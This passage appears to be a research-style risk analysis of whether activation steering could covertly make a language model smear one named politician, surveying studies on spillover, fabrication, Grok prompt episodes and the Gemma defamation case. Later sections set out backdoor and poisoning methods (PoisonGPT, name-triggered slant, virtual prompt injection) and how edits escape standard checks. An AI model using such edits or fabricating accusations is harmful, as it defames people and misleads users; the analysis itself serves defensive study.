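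They found a cleaner case in Gemma 2. Steering against a similar feature cut disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent of answers, while the share written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Some labels are less misleading. Amplifying another Qwen feature, labelled as humans creating art, steadily increased the related vocabulary, except for a slight dip at the highest strength. Someone modifying a model would have to try a feature at several strengths to learn what it does, and a feature labelled "praise for senators" might control something else.

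The Biden feature is a political example of the same problem. Tam labelled it by reading the 30 tweets on which it was most active, all on the Republican side. In 84 test prompts, this feature and four others related to policy were occasionally active in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but never in the instruction-tuned version. Steering individual features confirmed that they no longer affected the output. Someone who chose the Biden feature for its label probably wouldn't get attacks on Biden from the instruction-tuned version.

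### Spillover onto other subjects

Steering has not singled out Tolvick if it changes the tone of answers about Tolvick but also makes the model hostile to other people. In an early experiment in 2024, Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, Anthropic found off-target effects and a mismatch between the texts that activate a feature and the behaviour that steering it produces.

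*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured spillover inside the model. For 300 features in each of four models, the study added the feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. It then recorded whether the scores for the next token moved the same way in different passages, and how many other features changed in a later layer. Steering rarely moved the scores consistently, and it rarely changed only a few other features.

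Duan predicted some of these side effects from statistics computed before any steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions. Using these predictions to choose features reduced the disturbance to the rest of the model in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, but worked only partly in Gemma 2. The best predictors differed between models. A researcher can choose whichever feature steers most cleanly, but someone who wants to target Tolvick needs a feature for Tolvick, even if it has more side effects.

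Features for similar people may be especially hard to separate. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, features for related subjects point in similar directions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is close to those for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. If politicians cluster in the same way, steering along Tolvick's direction would also steer the model, less strongly, along those of her colleagues and rivals. No known study has measured this for politicians.

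Spillover can also affect writing style. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three open-weight models towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring an immediate reward. Another language model then rated the answers on 15 qualities, including formality, ambiguity, use of evidence and evaluative language. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and quality, 424 (86 per cent) showed a statistically significant side effect. Steered answers tended to be more ambiguous and contradictory, and to use more metaphors.

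A statistically significant change can be small, and the experiment included both weak and strong steering. The ratings also agreed only moderately with a human's on most qualities. Still, the number of affected qualities suggests that an edit meant to make Tolvick look unreliable would probably also change how much evidence an answer gives or how formal it sounds. Some of these changes might help a smear, though others would give an investigator more signs of the edit.

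### Applying the edit only when the person comes up

Even a general steering direction can target one person if the serving software applies it only in answers about that person. Adarsh and colleagues cite earlier work that steers a model only on prompts that meet a condition. In principle, a modifier could combine such a condition with a general direction for hostility. This would work even if the model had no Tolvick feature and knew little about her. Removal and scaling, two of the edits described earlier, have a built-in condition because they do nothing when the chosen direction is absent.

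Steering can also apply to just part of a prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), models chose between two tasks while the experimenters steered along a direction for preference. Steering the text of one task up and the other down moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. Steering only one task's text produced roughly half that swing. The effect of the same direction thus depended on where in the prompt it was applied. However, these results are for choices between tasks, and steering may not affect descriptions of people in the same way.

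A modifier can also change the edit from one message to the next, so steering one answer does not require steering the rest of the conversation. Chawla and Dhiman switched their neuron between its warm and distant settings during conversations, following a fixed schedule. The three raters judged that the character's tone had moved in the right direction after 18 to 21 of the 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 with a random neuron on the same schedule.

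Conditional steering would limit the spillover but not remove it. A check for the name "Tolvick" would miss a question that called her "the chair of the transport committee" and wrongly catch a question about a different Tolvick. If a user asked the model to compare her with another senator, steering it towards hostility in general could affect both descriptions. When the check worked, unrelated answers would stay the same, but the model could still portray other people and events in her story more negatively. No known study has tested conditional steering on the portrayal of a person.

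### Fluency

Readers are more likely to believe a smear if the answer reads like the model's usual writing. When steered, the "distant" character became somewhat less coherent, with its score falling from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6 on a five-point scale. It also sometimes dodged simple questions. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered character answered correctly in three of six trials and replied "Who cares about math" in others. The unsteered character answered correctly in all three of its trials.

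The same steering did less damage when Chawla and Dhiman gave the model ordinary assistant tasks without a character to play. The model's rated task performance fell only from 4.06 to 3.97 out of 5, and its warmth changed less. Someone who tested an edit on one kind of question could therefore misjudge how strong or noticeable it would be on another.

Common automatic checks can miss damaged text. In the disclaimer experiment with Qwen3, a standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of the 96 answers at the strength where the contemplative voice appeared. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added stricter tests for reused phrases and limited vocabulary. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Many of those that failed repeated the same few phrases. Some reports of successful steering are therefore less convincing, because the usual checks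 may have missed how poor the text was.

Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is not a reliable substitute. Adarsh and colleagues found that its correlation with each of their 15 qualities was at most 0.38. An answer could become more contradictory or use more loaded language without a large change in perplexity.

Steering does not always make the text incoherent. In the Gemma experiment that produced the collective "we", 88.9 per cent of answers passed the stricter tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a feature for science and AI put science and AI vocabulary into 50 to 80 per cent of answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres, yet 83.3 per cent of those answers passed too. An edit can therefore meet the fluency condition but fail the confinement condition because its effect spreads to unrelated subjects.

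Steering several features together may be riskier than steering one. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related Qwen features at once, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes. Suppressing any one of the three at the same setting left the recipes intact. If a model represents a politician through a set of features, changing the whole set could cause similar damage.

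Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector to undo steering's side effects on six qualities of the text, such as formality and depth of reasoning. It reversed about 78 per cent of the side effects they targeted, while about 93 per cent of the answers kept the intended behaviour. They corrected one quality at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an answer with many side effects.

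### Experiments on political output

The experiments closest to altering a politician's portrayal steer political opinions, votes and partisanship. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along directions for emotions and gave them a German questionnaire that voters use to compare their views with those of political parties. Their study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, recorded the models' answers to policy questions and the resulting ranking of parties.

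Steering Mistral-7B with positive emotions moved individual answers to the left, and steering it with negative emotions moved them to the right. The party ranking did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias appeared in concrete policy questions rather than in partisan identity. The ranking may have stayed the same partly because it adds up many answers. If the leading party agrees with the model on 24 statements and the next party on 18, two changed answers cannot reverse their order.

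The other two models hardly varied their answers. Qwen 2.5 kept the same answer on 89 per cent of the statements, and Gemma 2 did so on 95 per cent. The effect of steering therefore depends on the model as well as the direction chosen. The Mistral result suggests that changing a model's views on flood insurance would not necessarily change its view of Tolvick. It does not rule out changing that view with an edit aimed at her directly, because the study steered emotions rather than views of people.

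An October 2026 study of simulated voters found much larger but unintended shifts. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B predict how real survey respondents had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, based on details such as age, education and ideology. The model predicted some groups' votes less accurately than others'. To narrow this gap, the researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations for white voters and for Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

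They first tried the vector on 200 voters, doubling its strength each time:

| Steering | Predicted Democratic share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Weakest | 0.65 |
| Twice as strong | 0.73 |
| Four times as strong | 0.99 |
| Eight times as strong | 1.00 |

The respondents' actual Democratic share was also 0.58. At high strengths, the model predicted a vote for Biden almost every time and its answers became less fluent.

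Qi and colleagues then used the weakest setting on the full sample of 5,141 voters. It moved 315 predictions to the Democrat and 52 to the Republican, and the predicted Democratic share rose in every group. The largest error for a gender group rose from 5.2 to 10.1 percentage points. But the share of individual votes predicted correctly fell by only 0.6 points, too little to reveal the shift on its own.

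The experiment is direct evidence that steering can change how often a model picks one named candidate over another, even with a vector made for a different purpose. The effect was clearly not confined, because votes shifted across the whole simulated electorate. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the model portrays the candidates, since it could predict more votes for Biden without describing either candidate differently.

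*The Amplifying Mirror*, also by Tam (2026), comes closest to testing this on a named politician. Tam used the congressional tweets to find a direction in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. The model then completed 150 sentence openings while Tam either removed the direction or steered along it. Most of the openings were about contested policies, but one was "Bernie Sanders represents".

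With the partisan component removed, the model described Sanders plainly as a senator from Vermont and a 2020 presidential candidate. When Tam steered it to the left, it called him "a champion of the working class". When Tam steered it to the right, it wrote that he represents "the radical left". This is direct evidence that steering can alter the tone of a sentence about a living politician, but one prompt with one published completion per setting cannot establish a change in how the model portrays him.

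The same direction that changed how the model portrayed Sanders also changed what it wrote about healthcare, the minimum wage and the Supreme Court, so a user would see the slant on many subjects. Its effect was also not fully predictable. Steering to the right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare, a position usually associated with the left. In the later study, Tam notes that amplification sometimes moved text in the opposite direction to the one intended.

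Together, these experiments are evidence that steering can slant political text, including text about a well-known person, but they do not establish that it can slant text about one person only. To test that, a researcher could steer answers about Sanders and check whether answers about similar senators stayed the same, using equally strong steering in a random direction as a control. The researcher would also have to check the answers for factual errors, because Tam found that even the weakest partisan steering made the model attribute an invented quotation to a real member of Congress.

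## How steering can make a model invent facts about someone

The invented quotation in Tam's experiment was a side effect of pushing the model toward one party. A modifier could also make a model produce false statements without changing its tone or politics. When a model has no stored facts about a person, it can decline to answer or guess, and steering can affect which it does. It might guess, for example, that Maren Tolvick was born in Denver, and that claim may be false even if it is neutral and fluent.

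Some models invent facts about people without steering. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well language models recognise names, found that some models often said they did not know a person, while others always wrote a confident biography. Steering matters mainly for models that would otherwise say they do not know the person.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

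Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They studied two sizes of Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had each model complete sentences about them. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between. The labels describe what the model can recall, so a real film can be "unknown".

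They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80 per cent of unknown names and 10 per cent of known ones scores 0.7, the first share minus the second. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that respond to known names.

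A feature might score highly only because it responds to obscure films. Ferrando and colleagues therefore scored each feature separately on players, films, songs and cities, and ranked it by its lowest score. A feature that scored 0.5 on all four would rank above one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

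The best "known" feature in the smaller Gemma model was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" features were also active more often, and the "known" features less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

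### Steering the choice between answering and declining

These features came from dictionaries for the base model, but Google trained the chat version partly to decline when it lacks the facts. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals, with and without changes to the model:

| Change | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | Some, for every type of name |
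| Raise the "unknown" feature | Almost 100 per cent |
| Raise the "known" feature | Slightly fewer than without steering |
| Remove the "unknown" direction from the weights | Far fewer than without steering |

For the last test, they subtracted the part pointing along the "unknown" direction from every table of weights that writes to the residual stream. The effect is similar to that of the removal edit in the first section's worked example, but this change is permanent and needs no extra code while the model runs.

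The features therefore carried over from the base model to the chat model, unlike the Biden feature in Tam's study. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Raising the "unknown" feature would be better suited to making a model omit facts than invent them. Ferrando and colleagues used it to make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, and a modifier might likewise make a model say it doesn't know about Tolvick's flood law. To invent facts, a model has to refuse less often, and raising the "known" feature did little to reduce refusals, though it worked in individual cases. For example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering but made up an answer with it.

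The way attention retrieves facts partly explains this. When a model answers a question about a film, its later layers copy facts from the last token of the title to the end of the question. Raising the "unknown" feature weakened this copying even for famous names, and raising the "known" feature strengthened it. But if the model has stored no facts about a person, stronger attention to the name can't retrieve any, so the model can only make a plausible guess.

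### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the same choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model, by mapping which features contributed to its answers. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and it apologised that it could find no record of him. When they had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball".

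The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activity. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball" instead of declining.

To test the account, the researchers raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball. But raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. This is nearly the reverse of the result in Gemma, where raising the "unknown" feature had the strong effect.

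The researchers also cautioned that they had to steer much more strongly than the features normally activate, and that the features they found were probably only part of the mechanism.

In one of their examples, the model made an error without any steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. For a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Some of the "known" features were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised his name without having the fact it needed to answer correctly.

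A moderately famous politician like Tolvick may be in the same position. Her name appeared in the training data often enough for the model to recognise it, but the model learned few facts about her finances or first campaign. The safeguard may therefore already be weak on the questions where a false answer would hurt her.

### How well the result has held up

Later work has mostly confirmed that models register unfamiliar names, but it has raised doubts about how much a single feature controls. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. Raising the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model increased the share of non-answers from 33 to 79 per cent. But the published method pushes the feature far above any value it reaches on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it to a high but natural value, the share rose by only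 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

They then paired questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The model declined the unknown ones more often, by 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li copied the value of a feature from one question of each pair into the other and measured how much of that gap moved with it. They did the same with a direction made by subtracting average activations:

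| What they copied | Share of the gap closed when an unknown name got the known name's value | Share reproduced when a known name got the unknown name's value |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" SAE feature, Gemma | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| "Known" SAE feature, Gemma | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Averaged direction, Gemma | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Averaged direction, Llama | 0.07 | 0.89 |

The middle column bears on fabrication because it measures how far steering can make a model treat an unknown person as a known one. The two SAE features had no effect distinguishable from zero. The averaged direction in Gemma cut non-answers by about 17 points. The same method cut them by only about 3 points in Llama, though it was very effective at making the model decline to answer.

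All of these edits changed a single token at one layer. In a separate test on refusing instructions, Che and Li found that removing a direction in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Taking the "unknown" direction out of the weights may have worked so well for Ferrando and colleagues because that change applies everywhere.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, where they tried to make the smaller Gemma model decline more often when asked about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple classifier using the model's activations separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones without error. But amplifying an SAE feature for unrecognised names did not change how often the model declined. Adding a direction made from averaged activations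 made the model fabricate more, so an attempt to make a model more honest can have the effect that someone trying to smear a person would want.

They also compared the direction that detects invented names with the one that produces refusals. The two were about 83 degrees apart, so pushing along one hardly moves the model along the other. The angle was similar in all four models tested, but it did not predict which behaviours they could steer.

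Larger models are not obviously safer. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, but steering it alone had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 features together had a large effect. The model invented more answers, although it had at first seemed to be judging better when to answer. On entities it was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to none. The increase in invention is clear, but with so few correct answers to start with, this is weak evidence about how much knowledge the edit destroyed.

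Fabricated answers can also be coherent. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, report steering how readily a model makes up facts about unknown entities with little other disruption. Developers also use such methods to reduce fabrication. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train the benefit of steering into the model so that it answers "I don't know" more often, and *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that handle images to decline questions they cannot answer.

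### Making a model guess is different from choosing the guess

None of these studies made a model tell a chosen lie. They changed how often it answered, and the answer came from whatever the model already found plausible. Suppose a user asks what Tolvick was convicted of, and the unaltered model declines 80 per cent of the time. If steering abolished declining and left the proportions among the other answers alone, each would become five times as likely:

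new probability = old probability / (1 − 0.8)

| Answer | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.80 | 0 |
| "She has no convictions" | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| "Fraud" | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| "Bribery" | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With steering, a quarter of users would read about a crime that never happened, up from a twentieth. That might be enough for someone who wants to damage Tolvick in any way they can. But most users would still get the truth, and the false accusations would contradict one another. The same steering would produce a harmless error on a harmless question, such as giving the wrong birthplace.

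Getting a specific accusation takes more than this edit alone. Whoever modifies the model could also steer it toward hostility, which might make "fraud" more likely than "no convictions", though no known study has tried this with a person as the subject. They could instead change the weights to implant a chosen false fact. A user can also supply the accusation in the question.

Steering can sometimes pull a model's guess toward particular content. In one informal test on Gemma 2 2B, an experimenter took the features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the most likely next word. Stronger steering eliminated the effect. The test applied one real person's facts to another, and predicting a single word is much easier than sustaining an invented scandal with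 dates, names and a consistent story.

### Gemma and Marsha Blackburn

Even unaltered models can invent such a scandal. In October 2025, someone asked Google's open-weight model Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, quoted the answer in a letter to Google's chief executive. Gemma had answered that a state trooper accused her of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, and it also supplied links to news articles.

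None of it was true. Blackburn wrote that there was no such accusation or trooper, and that she had run for the state senate in 1998. The links led to error pages and unrelated stories.

VentureBeat identified the model as Gemma 3 and reported that Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Google said this was because non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Developers could still reach the models through Google's programming interface, according to the TechCrunch article reprinted by Senator Blackburn's office in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* quotes Google as calling hallucination an industry-wide challenge, "particularly smaller open models like Gemma".

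There is no known sign of tampering, and nobody has published an analysis of the model's activations on that question. The answer does fit the pattern in the Karpathy example, since the model probably recognised the name but had no facts about what it was asked. The question's wording may also have contributed. An article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025) called the question leading and pointed out that AI Studio has settings that can make falsehoods more likely.

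Blackburn saw a pattern of bias against conservatives, which one answer cannot establish. She also asked in her letter whether the fault lay in the training data, fine-tuning or "inference-layer behavior", meaning what happens while the model runs, which is when steering takes place. In a second letter in November, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had described such outputs as unavoidable in all language models. She objected that Gemini, Google's main commercial model, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. She also noted that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of other applications, which the removal from AI Studio did not affect. The Next Web (2026) reported that by April 2026 AI Studio was offering models from the next generation, Gemma 4, and users had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma.

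### Why honest errors give cover to deliberate ones

Anyone who steered one of those variants to fabricate would have an excuse, because the developer itself has said that such models make things up. The excuse would usually be believable. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 services running a model has been steered against Tolvick, and that the steered service falsely accuses her of a crime in 30 per cent of its answers to some question, compared with 2 per cent for the others. If someone asks each of the 1,000 services that question once, the steered one produces 0.3 false accusations on average and the other 999 produce about 20 in total. Only about 1.5 per cent of the false accusations come from steering, so a screenshot of one is much more likely to show an unintended error.

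Asking the same service many times would help an investigator detect steering. If it gave 30 false answers in 100 and the reference model gave 2, the difference would be hard to explain as ordinary error. Someone steering the model carefully could raise the rate to only 4 or 5 per cent, which would be harder to detect but would still mislead thousands of people on a busy service.

The confusion can also protect a developer. If a company's own model falsely accuses someone of a crime, the company can suggest that the answer came from a variant someone else had altered, or from a user's unusual settings. Without a record of which model produced the answer and how it was running, the accused person may be unable to disprove this or know whom to hold responsible.

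## What steering adds to other ways of altering a model

Someone who wants users to read that Maren Tolvick is corrupt can do this without steering, by putting the claim in a model's hidden instructions, retraining the model on hostile articles or posting the accusation online. The marginal risk of steering is the harm it makes possible beyond what the same person could do by these other means. Even a very harmful smear carries zero marginal risk if, without steering, it would have reached the same readers, convinced them equally and gone unnoticed for as long.

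The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over whether developers should release weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk open models add to that from closed models and older technology. Under their framework, an analyst should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then look for evidence of extra risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. OpenAI reasoned similarly before releasing open weights in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) emphasises harm relative to existing technology, because a developer can do little after releasing the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management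 Framework*, weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk at every stage of a model's life.

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in sexual images made of real people without their consent. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned image model lets someone with no skill make them of a person they choose. Written smears are different because almost anyone can already write one.

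A smear written by a person can also gain credibility from a trusted source. In 2005 an anonymous editor added a false claim to the Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, linking him to the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed there for about four months. It did harm because readers trusted the encyclopedia. Readers could trust an altered model in the same way, and the model could also answer follow-up questions and fit the smear to each one. But a model altered by other methods could do the same, so steering has to be compared mainly with those methods.

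| Method | Access needed | Cost | Selectivity | Control over content | Persistence | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Weights and serving software | Low, no training needed | Unproven for one person | Tone more than specific claims | While the code runs, unless built into the weights | Code on the server |
| Hidden instructions | The prompt | Almost none | Can name one person, but may spill over | High, can dictate claims | Until someone deletes the text | Text that users may extract |
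| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a developer's tuning service | Examples and computing time | Depends on the examples | High | Stays in every copy | Changed weights |
| Editing one fact | Weights | Low per fact | High, with some spillover | One claim at a time | Stays in every copy | A small change in the weights |
| Poisoned training data | A way to get text into the data | Low, but success is uncertain | High, a name can be the trigger | Moderate | Stays unless later training removes it | Examples in the data |
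| Writing the smear | None | An hour or less | Complete | Complete | While it stays online | The text itself |

### Hidden instructions and the Grok episodes

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, text that the deployer places before the user's message and that users usually do not see. The best-documented attempts to protect particular people with a system prompt involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok runs as a closed service, but anyone serving an open-weight model can write its system prompt just as easily.

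In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt, which xAI left open to view, told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). This one-sentence instruction produced an omission that flattered two people, and it failed because users could read it.

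Instructions can also have unintended effects. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball salaries and streaming services. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt. xAI then promised to publish its prompts.

The New York Times measured such side effects by running Grok with the prompts xAI had used at different dates and asking it 41 political questions. By 11 July, updates had moved more than half the answers to the right but about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version for businesses without these instructions gave more neutral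 answers. Prompts are therefore easy to use and powerful but, like Tam's partisan steering, imprecise.

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. It rated him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and called him the greatest person in modern history. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the posts then disappeared. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to make it misbehave. Engadget objected that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok 4.1.

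xAI had updated Grok's published prompts three days earlier, and The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found nothing in them that clearly explained the praise. They included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs. The praise appeared only in the version of Grok on X, Musk's social network. When The Verge asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with James, it answered that James had the better physique. The cause may therefore have been specific to the X version, such as an unpublished instruction or a difference in training, but outsiders could not tell which. There is no known sign that anyone used steering.

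Publishing a prompt does not prove that the company is using it, or that it is complete. After Grok made antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the prompt, but Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line was missing from the published history. A model can also favour someone without any instruction to do so. The same month, Grok 4 often searched for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions, although its prompt did not tell it to (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). xAI changed the prompt and said it was also working on a fix to the model.

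### Retraining, edited facts and poisoned data

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent under $300 on computing to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models into a conservative chatbot he called RightWingGPT. For Tolvick, the examples could be questions about her with hostile answers, mixed with ordinary answers about other senators so that the model learns to treat only her differently. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that others can download. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified version can therefore reach many users, whereas steering code on one person's server affects only that server's users.

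Someone who wants the model to repeat one lie can edit a single stored fact instead. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2023 with PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the open-weight model GPT-J. The copy said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon but otherwise answered normally. On a standard test of toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the name of the real developer, EleutherAI.

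Mithril used a published method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats part of an MLP as a lookup table W. When the model reads about a subject, the MLP multiplies W by a list of numbers k, the key, to produce another list that carries facts about the subject. To make it produce a chosen list v instead, a simplified version of the edit is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject with key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) times kᵀq / kᵀk. If q is at right angles to k, the output stays the same, but if that ratio is 0.1, it changes by a tenth as much as the edited subject's output. ROME keeps this spillover small by adding a correction based on the keys that occur in ordinary text. Tolvick's close colleagues may still have keys that overlap with hers.

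Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) later found wider side effects in *Can Editing Large Language Models Inject Harm?*. They used editing to insert false and biased statements, and found that inserting a single biased sentence could make a model more biased on unrelated subjects. A fact edit controls an accusation much better than steering does, but it too can affect unrelated subjects.

Poisoning requires no access to the finished model. The attacker plants examples in data that someone else will train on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2022), in *Spinning Language Models*, worked out how to tie a slant to a name. They trained models that summarised or translated text normally unless it contained a chosen word, such as the name of a politician or company. During training, a second model scored the tone of each output, and that score affected the loss only when the name was present:

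loss = error on the ordinary task + weight × distance from the desired tone

The altered models scored nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests of summary quality, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the slant.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2024), with Joe Biden as one target. They instructed a language model to describe him negatively, had it answer questions about him, and put the questions and answers into a training set without the instruction. A model trained on that set behaved as if it had been given the instruction. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1 per cent of the data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0 to 40 per cent. This is more direct evidence of a targeted smear than any steering experiment has produced, because the slant concerned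 a named politician and the researchers measured it over many questions.

The number of examples an attacker needs may not grow with the size of the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. But teaching a model a consistent slant about a person might take more documents.

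### Does steering work better than prompting?

Prompting is steering's closest rival because it also works at once and requires no training. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two, along with fine-tuning, on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The model had to work a concept into answers to unrelated requests. For the prompting condition, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include it. A judge model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the user's request (r) and fluency (f), and the benchmark combined them:

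score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and any answer with a zero scores 0. So a fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge would score 0 if the question was about tax.

Prompting averaged 0.89 and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, averaged 0.62. Steering vectors made from averaged activations scored 0.24 and SAE features 0.17. Wu and colleagues reached 0.54 with a direction they trained separately for each concept. With every steering method, the model followed the user's request less well as the steering strength increased.

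In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied with a paper claiming in its title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Steering with the features they had labelled from Stack Exchange tags came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but still fell short of prompting. It closed most of the gap with prompting on the score for including the concept, so the remaining loss must come from the steered model ignoring requests or writing less fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of "controlled damage".

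Their result also depends on choosing features that match a label well. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum, but someone targeting Tolvick would not have that freedom. They suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow prompts. That is a reasonable objection to a test of SAEs, but it doesn't affect marginal risk, because someone modifying the model can use that training too.

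AxBench measures mentions of a subject rather than tone. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with scores out of 100 for how well the answers displayed each one:

- For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9.
- For misbehaviour such as deception and flattery of the user, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4.
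- For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

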